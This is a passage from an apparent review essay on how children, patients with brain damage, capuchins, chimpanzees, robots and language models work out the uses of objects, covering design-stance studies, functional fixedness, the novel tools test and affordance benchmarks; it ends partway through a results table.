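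Tim German and Susan Johnson used similar stories and found no such preference in five-year-olds when they asked what the object was "really for". But when asked for the object's name, the five-year-olds preferred the one its designer had given it. A child can think that the person who makes a thing gets to name it, as parents name a baby, without thinking that the maker's purpose determines its function. This makes the answers to Matan and Carey's question about teapots harder to interpret, because they asked what the object *is*. They suspected that some of the four-year-olds who sided with the maker were relying only on this naming right.

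Kelemen and Carey reply that German and Johnson's stories may have been unclear. More than half of the adults initially went by design in half or fewer of their answers, so it is not surprising that children were undecided. The objection seems reasonable, but Defeyter, German and Hearing found a similar result in *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*. Adults went by design whether they were judging an object's function or its name, while four- and six-year-olds had no preference between design and current use when they judged its function, which is evidence against the view that children judge function by design by the age of six.

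In *Two- And Three-Year-Olds Infer And Reason About Design Intentions* (2004), researchers showed much younger children, aged two to four, versions of familiar objects that didn't work. Some looked broken, while others had added features that seemed deliberate. Children of all three ages were more likely to accept the broken ones as members of the usual category. They seem to have considered whether each object was meant to work.

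Kelemen and Carey think children build the design stance gradually, mostly between four and six. Children first think an object is for whatever its user wants to do, then that it has a lasting purpose of its own, and only later that this purpose depends on its maker. This account fits most of the evidence, including the two-year-olds who reserved one tool for the light, but it is flexible enough that it could also have fit many other results.

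The stories about teapots and lemon squeezers do not test physical inference, because the experimenter tells the child both uses and both work. The child does not have to infer the maker's purpose either, since it is given in the story. Judging the broken objects is closer to the problem of the mote spoon, because the child has to decide from an object's appearance whether a feature is deliberate.

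### Finding a second use

Functional fixedness is difficulty seeing other uses for an object because one knows its usual purpose. Young children might therefore have an advantage over older ones. In a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people had to attach a candle to a vertical surface using a box, some tacks and a book of matches. The preferred solution was to use the box as a platform for the candle. People found this solution less often, and more slowly, when the box was full of tacks than when it was empty.

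In *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, German and Defeyter (2000) gave 60 children a problem about a toy bear who wants to reach a high shelf. The bear has some building blocks and a box, among other things. A tower of blocks is too low unless the child turns the box over and builds on top of it. For half of the children, the other things started inside the box, and for the rest they lay beside it. Researchers have since compared children with language models on substitute-tool problems of this kind.

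When the box began full, the five-year-olds who solved the problem took 45 seconds on average, while the six- and seven-year-olds took nearly two minutes. When it began empty, the seven-year-olds were fastest, at 29 seconds. Each group had only ten children, and some never used the box, so these averages come from very few children. But the researchers also report a larger replication with 100 children, in which the difference between the ages was clearer.

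The younger children may have had less experience of putting things in boxes. *Acquiring an understanding of design* (Defeyter and German, 2003) tested this possibility with a toy animal stuck in the middle of a transparent tube. The child had to push it out with one of six objects. In one experiment the right object was a long pencil or a long straw. In another it was an invented rod that either lit up a special cup or made a box play a sound. The experimenter demonstrated these uses to half the children in each experiment, and all of those children could say afterwards what the rods were for. Each experiment had 120 children, with 20 of each age in each condition. The results follow, with the replication of the box problem for comparison.

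| Problem and measure | Age | Usual use shown | Usual use not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box as a step: used the box | 5 | 64% | 65% |
| | 7 | 18% | 89% |
| Pencil or straw in the tube: chose it first | 5 | 60% | 80% |
| | 6 | 40% | 80% |
| | 7 | 40% | 95% |
| Invented rod in the tube: chose it first | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| | 6 | 35% | 95% |
| | 7 | 40% | 80% |

The six-year-olds had no more experience with the light-making rod than the five-year-olds, so long use can't explain why only the older children got stuck. Defeyter and German argue that the older children had acquired the design stance. Once they knew that the rod was for making light, they treated this as a central fact about it, while the five-year-olds still thought that a thing is for whatever someone wants to do with it. "Immunity" may be too strong a word, since the five-year-olds did somewhat worse with the pencil and straw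 after a demonstration, though not significantly.

Kelemen and Carey doubt that the design stance is responsible. Kelemen tested three- to five-year-olds on both their susceptibility to fixedness and their tendency to judge objects by their original purpose, and did not find the expected relationship between the two. In a related task, seven-year-olds who had to think of uses for things like bricks stuck to conventional uses more than five-year-olds did, but the difference disappeared when the instructions made clear that entirely new uses were acceptable. After a year or two at school, children may just assume that adults want the normal answer.

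Fixedness can also appear much earlier. A figure caption in a Macmillan textbook describes a 2007 experiment by Barrett, Davis and Needham in which 12- and 18-month-olds used a new tool to turn on a light, but failed to use a spoon in a new way for the same purpose. Infants this young presumably don't have the design stance, so familiarity can produce fixedness without it, even if familiarity wasn't the cause with the invented rods.

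Two-year-olds avoided crushing a cracker with the light tool, while five-year-olds were willing to push a toy out of a tube with the light rod. The two-year-olds had another tool that worked just as well, so they lost nothing by keeping one tool for each job, whereas the other rod in the tube problem was too short. These results are compatible, since children can prefer to use a tool for its usual job and still be able to use it for something else when necessary.

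The children who saw no demonstration in the tube problem provide some of the best evidence of physical inference in these experiments. Among them, 75% of the five-year-olds and a higher share of the older children chose the long rod first. A random choice among the six objects would have been right about 17% of the time. The children could have got the idea of poking from ordinary sticks, but they had to compare the rods with the tube to work out which one to use, and they did so without knowing that the long rod was for making light or music.

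## Brain injury and animal studies: knowing a use versus working one out

A healthy adult who picks up a hammer can remember what it is for, and can also see that it is heavy at one end and easy to swing. Since both lead to the same action, watching the person drive in a nail doesn't show which they relied on. But some strokes and brain diseases damage one ability and largely spare the other, so neuropsychologists can study patients with these conditions to find out whether recall and physical inference are separate.

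Apraxia is a disorder of skilled action that often follows damage to the left side of the brain. In 1928, a researcher called Moorlaas proposed that people with apraxia can identify an object and remember its purpose but don't know how to use it for that purpose. Testing this idea requires unfamiliar objects, so that nobody can rely on memory.

### The novel tools test

Goldenberg and Hagmann (1998), in *Tool Use and Mechanical Problem-Solving in Apraxia*, devised a test with unfamiliar tools. The patient sees a cylinder standing in a socket, chooses the tool that can lift it out, and lifts it. The scoring sheet for the University of Konstanz's *Novel Tools Test* describes how particular tools fit particular cylinders. One goes underneath a pyramid, for example, and another goes over a tube, which the patient then has to fold or jam before lifting.

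A tool is right if it lifts the cylinder, so the examiner doesn't have to decide whose intention counts, as they would with the mote spoon. Strictly speaking, the test is for affordances more than functions. It rules out recall, but not every kind of resemblance to familiar objects. Seifert, Gulde and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of left ventro-dorsal stream stimulation on novel tool use*, accept that people may draw some analogies with things they know, such as when deciding how to grip a tool.

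Goldenberg and Hagmann tested 42 patients with left brain damage and language problems, 22 with right brain damage and 22 controls. They asked participants to mime using familiar tools with empty hands, to test whether they could retrieve the instructions for those tools. Participants then used the same tools. In *Tool use disorders after left brain damage*, Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues (2014) converted these scores and those of 35 other studies into percentages. Most of the studies used only some of the tasks. The averages below give more weight to larger studies.

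| Task | Controls, 1998 | Left brain damage, 1998 | Controls, average | Left brain damage, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mime using a familiar tool | 84% | 50% | 92% | 66% |
| Use a familiar tool | 99% | 92% | 97% | 84% |
| Solve a mechanical problem, usually with a novel tool | 100% | 85% | 85% | 68% |

The results of individual patients are more informative than the averages. Patients with left brain damage who mimed badly also tended to choose the wrong novel tools, but some did badly on one task and normally on the other. The only patients who made mistakes with real familiar tools had failed both tasks. We should expect this if people can use a hammer either by remembering how or by working it out, and usually need only one.

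Miming is a rather poor measure of recall, though. Baumard and colleagues discuss the possibility that it depends on working memory, because the person has to keep an absent object in mind, or on the ability to communicate by gesture. Someone might know what scissors are for and still be unable to mime using them. Lifting the cylinder is also an imperfect measure of physical inference, because it takes manual skill. The patients with right brain damage had trouble using the novel tools but not choosing them, so tool choice is a better measure than success in lifting.

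### Losing one ability and keeping the other

Hodges, Spatt and Patterson (1999), in *What and How*, used more direct tests of object knowledge. Two of their three patients had semantic dementia, a disease in which the temporal lobes shrink and people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Both did badly at identifying familiar objects and on picture tests of what those objects are for, but they chose and used the novel tools flawlessly and without effort.

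The third patient had corticobasal degeneration, a disease that had shrunk the patient's parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. This patient had nearly normal knowledge of what familiar objects are for, but used them badly and chose the wrong novel tools.

The patients with semantic dementia also tried to work out what the familiar objects were for from their structure, sometimes successfully but often wrongly. A corkscrew would pose much the same problem for them as the mote spoon does for most people. Its shape suggests that it twists into something fairly soft, but not that it is meant for corks.

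Three patients are very few, but *Tool use disorders in neurodegenerative diseases* reports the same contrast in larger groups. The 16 patients with semantic dementia had trouble selecting familiar tools but solved mechanical problems about as well as the 31 healthy controls. The seven patients with corticobasal syndrome, the set of symptoms typical of the other disease, had trouble with the mechanical problems but kept their knowledge of objects. Both patterns appeared among 31 patients with Alzheimer's disease.

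The evidence from corticobasal disease is the weaker half of this contrast, because the disease also disrupts movement. *Dyspraxia in a patient with corticobasal degeneration*, by Graham, Zeman and colleagues, describes a man with an "alien limb", which moves without its owner intending it to. *Physical understanding in neurodegenerative diseases* (2022), a review by Baumard, Lesourd and colleagues, concludes that patients with corticobasal disease probably fail mechanical problems because of their movement difficulties, and that those with Alzheimer's fail because of other cognitive problems. It also concludes that people with these diseases probably lose physical understanding itself only at a late stage. Movement difficulties are less likely to explain why a patient picks the wrong tool, as the one in the 1999 study did, but that is a single case.

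Evidence from strokes is also hard to interpret because strokes usually damage large areas. *The neural basis of human tool use* (Orban and Caruana's review) suggests that patients may lose tool use and the ability to imitate gestures together only because neighbouring regions support them. The correlation between miming and choosing novel tools could have a similar explanation. So there is good evidence that people can work out what an object does without remembering what it is for, but weaker evidence that brain damage can remove the ability to work this out while sparing the memory.

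A single test score may not show whether a patient knows what objects are for or can work it out. Suppose an examiner tests ten household objects and ten novel tools and reports only the total. A patient who has lost all knowledge of household objects could score 50% by getting every novel tool right, and a patient with the opposite problem could also score 50%. If the examiner uses only household objects, a patient with poor physical inference could get a perfect score, and one with excellent physical inference could do badly.

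Even tests with household objects don't measure recall alone. The patients with semantic dementia did better when given only one tool and the object it goes with, and the researchers think they were partly making up for lost knowledge by reasoning about the mechanics. Seeing a hammer beside a nail, for example, gives away much of the answer. Performance on mechanical problems is associated with familiar tool use after left brain damage, but the 2022 review found that it doesn't predict familiar tool use well in dementia.

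### Technical reasoning and its critics

The psychologist François Osiurak and his collaborators call the ability that semantic dementia spares "technical reasoning". Osiurak, Federico and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shaping the physical world to our ends* that people gain mechanical knowledge by handling things, usually without being able to put it into words. When people face a new problem, they use this knowledge to simulate a mechanical action with the objects in front of them, such as pulling a ring with a hook. The simulation predicts the effects of the action and guides their hand movements. If this account is right, people who pass the novel tools test have a world model in the predictive sense, at least for simple mechanics.

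The rival explanation is that people store the movements that go with each tool, and that apraxia damages this store. A commentary on *Effects of dividing attention on memory for declarative and procedural aspects of tool use* objects that patients have no stored movement for a tool they have never seen. Also, the main difficulty in these tasks is choosing the tool, which happens before any movement with it.

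Osiurak and colleagues looked for technical reasoning in healthy brains. In a scanner, 34 people saw a cube trapped in a glass box and had four seconds to work out how to move it before choosing between two tools. Another 35 people solved problems about pouring water, abstract pattern puzzles, and cartoons whose endings depended either on physics alone or also on a character's intentions. An area of the left parietal lobe called PF was active in the tasks that involved physics but not in the pattern puzzles. Adding intentions to the cartoons activated other areas as well, which suggests that reasoning about a tool's maker and reasoning about its mechanics are at least partly separate.

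However, activity in an area doesn't show that the task depends on it. Seifert and colleagues tested this by using magnetic pulses to disrupt brain activity in 37 healthy people. They targeted either the region of the left parietal lobe that earlier scans had linked to novel tools or a region further forward. They expected participants to do worse on the novel tools test, but participants chose and lifted as successfully as with sham pulses, and their hand movements changed only slightly. This result doesn't support the account, but it doesn't refute it either, because the participants may have compensated for a brief disruption.

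*The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, a scanning experiment on how people learn to make tools, reports a second disappointing result. The researchers predicted that the network would be active during teaching, observation and reverse engineering. It was active during teaching and partly during observation, but not during reverse engineering, which seems closest to puzzling over a finished artifact. However, reverse engineering involves working out how something was made, which is a different problem from working out what it does.

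Other critics think the trouble lies in perceiving affordances. Osiurak (2013) argued against this view in *Apraxia of tool use is not a matter of affordances*. *Stable and variable affordances are both automatic and flexible* defends the view with the example of a patient who grasps a hammer and moves it back and forth over the table. Such a patient may be failing to respond to what the hammer affords. Hodges and colleagues also thought that seeing or feeling an object could trigger its use without any knowledge of that particular object, which is closer to Gibson's view than to Osiurak's.

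I don't think the novel tools test can show whether someone perceives directly that a hook will lift a ring or simulates it, because they would choose the hook either way. To learn more about what the person can predict, the examiner would have to ask what would happen if the hook were made of rubber or the cylinder were ten times heavier.

### Monkeys and the weight of a stone

Animals can't have read what a tool is for, but they may have had years of practice with similar ones. Visalberghi, Addessi and colleagues (2009), in *Selection of Effective Stone Tools by Wild Bearded Capuchin Monkeys*, studied eight monkeys in Brazil that routinely cracked palm nuts with stones. In each trial, a monkey got a nut and a choice of two or three stones, only one of which would work well. Some stones were natural, and others were artificial so that the researchers could make a large stone light or a small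 one heavy. The table gives totals across all the monkeys.

| Choice of stones | Touched the effective stone first | Carried it to the anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Firm or crumbly, similar weight | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Large and heavy, or small and light | 71 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Same size, one heavier | 47 of 76 | 65 of 76 |
| Small and heavy, or large and light | 62 of 77 | 77 of 77 |
| Large and heavy, large and light, or small and light | 21 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

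When size and weight conflicted, every monkey carried the small, heavy stone in every trial, including its first. So the monkeys weren't just choosing big stones, and they didn't need practice in the experiment. With three stones, they touched the effective one first about a third of the time, as expected by chance, but always ended up carrying it. They found out the weight by moving, lifting or tapping the stones. They tapped in 48% of the trials with three stones and never tapped the natural stones, whose appearance was a reliable guide.

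This is impressive, but a monkey could get all the choices about weight right by following the rule "carry the heaviest". The choice between firm and crumbly stones needs another rule, but the monkeys could have learned it from experience, since the stones were like those they usually met. Visalberghi and colleagues credit the monkeys' lifelong experience with nuts and stones. Massaro, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Wild bearded capuchin (Sapajus libidinosus) select hammer tools*, found that the monkeys also considered the distance to the anvil, so they don't simply maximise weight. Still, a better test of physical inference might offer a heavy block of soft rubber and a lighter stone that is just heavy enough to crack the nut. A monkey that had only learned about weight should take the rubber.

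### Chimpanzees, habits and categories

Habit can also hide what an animal is able to do. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (Gruber, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which two groups of wild chimpanzees in Uganda had to get honey out of a hole. One group used sticks. The other used sponges made of chewed or crumpled leaves, as they did for water. When the researchers provided a stick with its leaves still on, the first group dipped the stick in the honey and the second pulled off the leaves to make a sponge. The chimpanzees in the stick-using group all knew how to make sponges, but none made one in the original experiment. An animal that ignores an affordance may therefore have a favourite technique, much like a person with functional fixedness.

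Knowing what a particular tool does is also different from grouping tools together. In *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees*, Gruber, Frick and colleagues (2019) tested whether chimpanzees and children would group tools. An experimenter opened a box in one way with a hammer and in another with a pizza slicer, then touched it with a disguised spoon and a door wedge, which did nothing. The participants learned to match identical objects. Occasional unrewarded trials, in which there was no identical match, tested whether they would pair the hammer with the slicer and the spoon with the wedge.

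Only three of the six chimpanzees learned the matching game well enough to take part. One of them, Ai, paired objects by function in 75 of 128 trials (59%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other two did so in 45% and 30% of trials. Gruber and colleagues calculate that a chimpanzee who was guessing would have about a 3% chance of scoring as well as Ai. But if all three were guessing, the chance that at least one would score that well is about 9%, so the result is weak evidence that chimpanzees have a category of tools. The study doesn't show whether they can infer an object's function, because the experimenter had shown them what each object did.

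The 63 children were aged seven to eleven, by which age children have usually begun to take the design stance. Yet the youngest paired objects by function only 53% of the time, and the older groups 60% to 68%. Only 25 children said afterwards that they had followed a rule based on function. They made about 13 such pairings out of 16, while the rest made about 8. The children had just spent most of the game matching identical objects, and nobody had told them that opening the box mattered, so the low scores probably don't mean that most of them had no idea what a tool was.

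## Robots that work out what an object can be used for

A capuchin that picks the right stone for cracking a nut might be predicting what the stone will do, or just following the rule "carry the heaviest", and it is hard to tell which by watching. Engineers know much more about why a robot succeeds, because they wrote its program or chose the data it learned from. If a program can recognise unfamiliar chairs using a few rules about shape, then the task requires no more than those rules, although people may do it differently.

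Engineers can also remove one part of a robot's program and see what the robot can no longer do. Strokes provide similar but less precise evidence about people, because they rarely damage only one thing.

### Rules about shape

Stark and Bowyer's *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition* describes a program that defines kinds of object purely by their function. An early version from 1991 recognised only chairs. Its input was a complete 3D description of an object's surfaces, with the object at any angle, and it had no robot body or camera.

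To look for a simple chair, the program lists every surface the right size for one person to sit on. It turns the object to make each one level, and keeps those that end up at a suitable height, with room above and in front for a person's torso and legs. It then works out where the object would touch the ground and whether its centre of mass lies above the area between those points. It repeats this check with a weight at various places on the seat. For a straight-backed chair, it also looks for an upright surface close to the seat. The permitted sizes come from ergonomics research, and the program has no stored model of any particular chair.

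Its designers tested it on 101 objects. It classified 37 of the 38 objects they considered chairs as chairs, along with 17 of the other 63. One of these was a rubbish bin, which it accepted because someone could turn the bin over and sit on its base. Although the bin wasn't made to be a chair, the program had correctly identified that it could be used as a seat. Stark and Bowyer later extended the program to more categories and over 250 objects, and most of its disagreements with people were still of this kind.

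The stability check does predict what will happen when someone sits down, but Stark and Bowyer did most of the other physical inference themselves when they decided what a chair needs. The program would accept a chair made of wet cardboard. In *Recognizing Object Function Through Reasoning About 3-D Shape and Dynamic Physical Properties*, Stark (1994) addresses this problem by treating the judgement from shape as a guess, then applying forces to parts of the object to see how they deform.

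### Links learned from grasping and tapping

A robot can also learn for itself which features of an object matter. In *Learning Object Affordances*, Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2008) had a humanoid robot grasp, tap and touch balls and boxes. The robot recorded each object's colour, shape and size, its own action, and the effect, such as how fast the object moved.

The robot used these records to learn a Bayesian network, a set of variables with links showing which ones affect the probabilities of which others. Suppose 18 of 20 balls rolled away when the robot tapped them, but only 2 of 20 boxes did. The network would link shape to movement and predict that a new ball has about a 90% chance of rolling away when tapped. If red and blue objects behaved alike, the data would not support a link between colour and movement.

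The robot can use the same network to predict an action's effect or to choose an action that will produce a desired effect. It can also imitate a person by observing the effect of their action and finding an action of its own with the same effect.

This is a simple world model in the predictive sense. In *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano call learned affordances a "general world model", although "general" seems too strong for a few actions on simple objects. Gibson, by contrast, thought that perceiving affordances required no detailed model of the world, as Jamone, Ugur and colleagues (2018) point out.

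The network predicts how a new object will behave from its similarity to familiar ones, comparing only the features that have turned out to matter. This is better than comparing overall appearance, since a new colour won't change the prediction. But a ball half full of sand has the shape and size of an ordinary ball, so the network would wrongly predict that it will roll.

How an agent stores what it has learned about tools also affects what it can do with a new one. Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, simulated an agent that could reach rewards using a vertical tool, a horizontal tool or the two combined. One version of the agent treated each tool as a separate item. After learning to use the two simple tools, it still had to explore to discover what the combined tool could do. Another version represented tools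 by what they let it do, and could work out in advance that it needed a tool with both properties. The simulation had only two rooms, so it illustrates the idea more than it provides evidence about real robots.

### Simulating someone sitting down

In *Is That a Chair?*, Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019) replaced Stark and Bowyer's checklist with a physics simulation. They describe the robot as "imagining" a person sitting on the object. They define a chair as something that can stand on flat ground in a way that lets a typical person sit on it stably.

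The program first drops a virtual copy of the object from many starting angles to find the positions it can rest in, which for a chair might be upright, on its back or on its side. For each position, the program drops a jointed human figure onto the object 54 times, from three places and facing 18 directions. A drop counts as sitting if the torso ends up roughly upright, the thighs are roughly level and the seat is at a reasonable height. Both thighs and either the chest or head must also touch the object, so a stool would fail. If enough drops succeed, the program classes the object as a chair and reports which way up it goes.

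Wu and colleagues used 30 chairs to set the thresholds, then tested the program on computer models of 100 chairs and 200 other household objects, all turned at random. It classified 97.0% correctly. Two neural networks trained on images of thousands of objects scored 83.0% and 86.3%. But the networks scored 99.3% and 99.0% when every object was upright, so the simulation's main advantage was with objects in odd orientations.

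One of the "chairs" had no seat and another had only two legs. Both networks classed both objects as chairs when they were upright, while the simulation rejected both. Like a mote spoon with its holes soldered shut, these objects look much like working ones but can't do their job.

The simulation's mistakes came partly from treating each object as a single rigid block with the density of wood. It therefore accepted a television stand, because the figure could lean back on the open door, and a radio, because the figure could lean on the aerial. The calculation may have been correct for a rigid block of that shape, but it ignored the fact that doors swing and aerials bend.

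Wu and colleagues also scanned 50 real chairs, and the program found the right way up for all of them. They scanned no other real objects, so the test didn't measure how often the program would mistake a real coffee table for a chair. A follow-up, *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (2021), used simulated sitting in experiments with a real robot and chairs it had not encountered before.

This program clearly has a world model in the predictive sense, but its programmers supplied the physics and specified which action it should try. It could determine that a mote spoon is not a chair, but not what the spoon is for.

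### Predicting what the camera will show

In *Improvisation through Physical Understanding*, Xie, Ebert and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to predict how the view from its camera would change as the arm moved, without giving it any laws of physics.

People guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations with 20 tools, mostly sweeping, scraping and wiping. The training data also included about 21,000 recordings of random movements, 5,052 of which involved tools. Another 1,754 recordings showed the arm making movements like those in the demonstrations. One neural network learned to generate movements that a demonstrator might make. Another learned to predict the next images from the current image and the planned movements.

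To set a task, a person clicks on some objects in the camera image and on the places where they should go. The first network generates 100 sequences of movements, and the second predicts a video for each, including where the selected objects will end up. The planner picks the sequences predicted to bring the objects closest to their goals and tries variations on them. After three rounds, the arm carries out the best sequence.

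Xie and colleagues measured how far the objects ended up from their goals. The table gives averages over ten tasks with tools from the training data and ten different tasks with new tools. Since the tasks differed, the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Method | Familiar tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6.4 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Video prediction learned only from random movements | 12.8 cm | 11.4 cm |
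| Planning without movements suggested by demonstrations | 15.5 cm | 13.0 cm |
| Imitation without video prediction | 17.0 cm | 14.1 cm |

With new tools, the full system got the objects within 5 cm of the goal in six of ten tasks and missed by more than 8 cm in the other four.

The robot did much worse when it could only imitate the demonstrations, which is good evidence that it was using its predictions to choose actions. But it did nearly as badly when it had to plan without suggestions from the demonstrations. It usually couldn't find movements that picked up the tool, so its predictions were little help.

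When the model had learned only from random movements, it tended to predict that the arm would pick up a tool when the arm actually missed.

Whether the full system used a tool depended on the task. It used one to sweep two objects along, but pushed a single object directly. It also swept up rubbish with a water bottle and used a knife to push scraps to the edge of a cutting board. The robot had never learned what knives are for, so it had no functional fixedness about the knife.

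About two thirds of the training recordings came from an existing public dataset of random movements. But Xie and colleagues made the recordings with tools themselves, so they knew which tools the robot had practised with and could test it on others. The actions were less novel than the tools. Almost all the tasks involved sweeping, wiping or hooking, and the robot relied entirely on vision, so its success is only weak evidence that it could learn to cut something or turn a screw.

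### People and a simulation play the same game

*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) compares how a program and people play the Virtual Tools game. Each level shows a two-dimensional scene and three oddly shaped tools. The player has to get a red object into a green area by choosing one tool and where to put it. Gravity and collisions then determine what happens, and the player can't intervene. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player can try again. Depending on the level, the tool might need to launch a ball, prop up a platform or block something's path.

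The researchers recruited 94 people, who each played 14 levels and could move on from a level after two minutes. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. Everyone solved the easiest level, but 69% of those who tried the hardest failed to solve it.

The program, called "Sample, Simulate, Update", works as follows:

1. It picks a movable object and considers putting a random tool somewhere above or below it.
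2. It simulates the result four times, with random errors in the collisions because people can't predict collisions exactly.
3. It scores the idea by how much closer the red object gets to the green area than it would have without a tool. If the red object would have come no closer than 10 cm on its own, but gets within 2 cm on average in the simulations, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.
4. If the score is high enough, it makes the move in the game. If it has considered five ideas without finding a good one, it tries the best of them.
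5. It learns from both simulated and real results, so that it suggests more ideas like those that scored well.

The program made 4.2 attempts per level on average, close to the human figure. The levels that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for the program, with a correlation of 0.71 for the number of attempts and 0.86 for the proportion solved. The researchers then tested the program, without adjusting it, on ten new levels with 50 new people, and the correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.95.

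On the first 20 levels, the program matched the human results less closely when the researchers removed its starting assumptions about where to put tools, its simulations or its learning between attempts. On the ten new levels, removing the learning made no reliable difference to the match.

Allen and colleagues also replaced the simulations and initial ideas with a neural network that had practised on 4,500 randomly generated levels. The network solved levels at barely better than chance. This suggests that practice on similar levels is not an easy substitute for predicting what a tool will do, although a result from one 2019 learning method doesn't show that the game is impossible to learn without a simulator.

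The people in this experiment may not have learned much about physics from their failed attempts. A version of the program that revised its estimates of weight, friction and bounciness matched people about as well as one that learned nothing between attempts. Perhaps people already knew enough physics and used their failures to decide what to try next.

People and the program also clearly differ on some levels. In one, a container has to be tipped over to release a ball. The program quickly found that it could put a tool underneath, but many people kept dropping things on the container from above. In another, one tool fits perfectly into a hole. Many people noticed this quickly, but the program succeeded only 10% of the time, because it can't detect that a tool fits without simulating it. Noticing the fit could be physical inference, but I suspect it is partly the design stance, since a perfect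 fit suggests that whoever made the level meant the tool to go there.

The program is also given the positions and shapes of everything in the scene, and a physics engine to predict how it will all behave. A robot in a cluttered kitchen has to work out the positions and shapes from its camera images.

### What "unseen" means in 2026

Newer systems learn from much larger datasets. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe *AFUN* as a step towards an affordance foundation model, meaning a single model that can handle a wide range of objects and tasks. The model takes a colour image with depth information and an instruction such as "open the drawer", then marks the part of the object to touch and predicts the path that part will follow through space.

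The model combines existing neural networks for understanding images and text, outlining objects and interpreting 3D shapes. Wang and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained a few additional components. To teach the model about motion, they gathered simulated tasks, scans of real rooms, and recordings of people and robots handling objects. They filtered more than 1.2 million clips down to 59,867 training examples.

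On eight sets of test images, the regions AFUN marked overlapped the correct ones by 69.3% on average, compared with 45.4% for the best of the other systems. AFUN had trained on other images from several of the same collections, however. Its tests of motion used three stricter ways of keeping test data separate:

| Test set | Withheld from training | Examples | Contact on the correct part | Average error at the end of the path |
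|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFUN's own | These examples | 121 | 81.0% | 14 cm |
| SceneFun3D | These scenes | 721 | 67.3% | 44 cm |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | The whole dataset | 156 | 62.2% | 32 cm |

None of the competing systems that chose their own contact point touched the correct part more than 28% of the time. So AFUN is a large improvement, but it still chose the wrong place in more than a third of the examples from the dataset it wasn't trained on.

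Wang and colleagues also used AFUN to control a real robot arm, with a separate program to work out how to grip things. The arm picked up a screwdriver and took the lid off a pot every time, and opened a drawer and a microwave 80% of the time. AFUN needed no extra training for this robot.

These success rates are impressive, but the objects were not strictly novel. Withholding a dataset keeps its recordings out of training, but the model may still have trained on other examples of the same kinds of object, such as drawers. AFUN's training data includes many recordings of people and robots handling household objects, and its image-and-text model was almost certainly trained on examples of screwdrivers and microwaves. The robot may be using learned information about how microwave doors open, or relying on their resemblance to other doors.

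AFUN's failures are more revealing. It could not accurately predict the motions for using a spray bottle or a car's sun visor, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of anything similar in its training dataset. The image-and-text model had presumably encountered plenty of spray bottles, but that wasn't enough for AFUN to predict how the trigger moves. Two examples don't prove much, but they suggest that AFUN predicts motion largely by resemblance to motions it has trained on, and predicts poorly when there is no close match.

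The same difficulty affects trials of generalist robot policies, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, and of robots that plan with learned world models. If a robot's software includes a model trained on web images or videos, keeping an appliance out of the robot's practice does not make the appliance novel. Developers would also have to check that model's training data, or build an appliance that nobody has photographed. For example, they could build a microwave with an ordinary handle but a door that slides upwards, and test whether the robot predicts that the door will swing open.

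## Tests of AI models on new uses for named objects

Researchers usually test AI models' knowledge of objects by asking questions, because most models have no body. Asking what a hammer is for would only test recall, so researchers ask how to do a job without the usual tool, such as driving in a nail when only a saucepan, a screwdriver and a saw are available. The model gets the names of these familiar objects, or clear pictures of them, and has to find an unusual use for one.

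*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Glenberg and Robertson asked people to judge sentences about a man drying his feet with a towel, a shirt or a pair of glasses. People could tell the possible uses from the impossible ones, but Latent Semantic Analysis, a program that uses statistics about which words occur together, could not. In 2022 Jones and colleagues gave the same sentences to three language models. GPT-3 could tell the difference to some extent, though less well than people, and the smaller models BERT and RoBERTa could not. GPT-3 was trained only on text, so text must contain at least some information about what shirts and glasses can be used for.

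*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) made the task harder by including a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The right answer is the plant pot, because the cup can stand inside it, even though the pot is unrelated to coffee. The lid is the tempting choice because it goes with coffee, but it won't protect the person's fingers.

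The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the object that would work in 85.2% of cases, and the 30 adults in 95.7%. GPT-4 scored 75.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 58.9%, compared with 33% for guessing. When asked which object "goes best" with the missing tool, GPT-4 did about as well as the adults. Yiu and colleagues conclude that language models, like libraries, pass on what people already know, and that learning from text may not be enough for finding new uses.

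Gjerde and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, and that nobody concludes from the children's lower score that they can't find new uses for things. This seems right. GPT-4's score of 75.9% is hard to explain if it can only choose the object associated with the task, such as one that goes with coffee, since that answer was always wrong.

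### Hammering with a saucepan

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems of the same type, so that models could not have memorised the questions. Each problem has one object that could replace the missing tool but has little to do with it, two that go with the tool but wouldn't work, and one that is irrelevant. For example, the options for replacing the hammer were a saucepan, a screwdriver, a saw and a picture frame.

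In the first experiment, GPT-4o scored about 12 points below 100 British adults when it could reply only with the name of an object. When it assessed each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one point below the adults. The second experiment had 296 people, more models and two new conditions. One added five wrong options, and the other showed the four original objects as pictures.

| | Four options, in words | Nine options, in words | Four options, in pictures |
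|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each option | 86.0% | – | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each option | 81.0% | – | 59.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | – |
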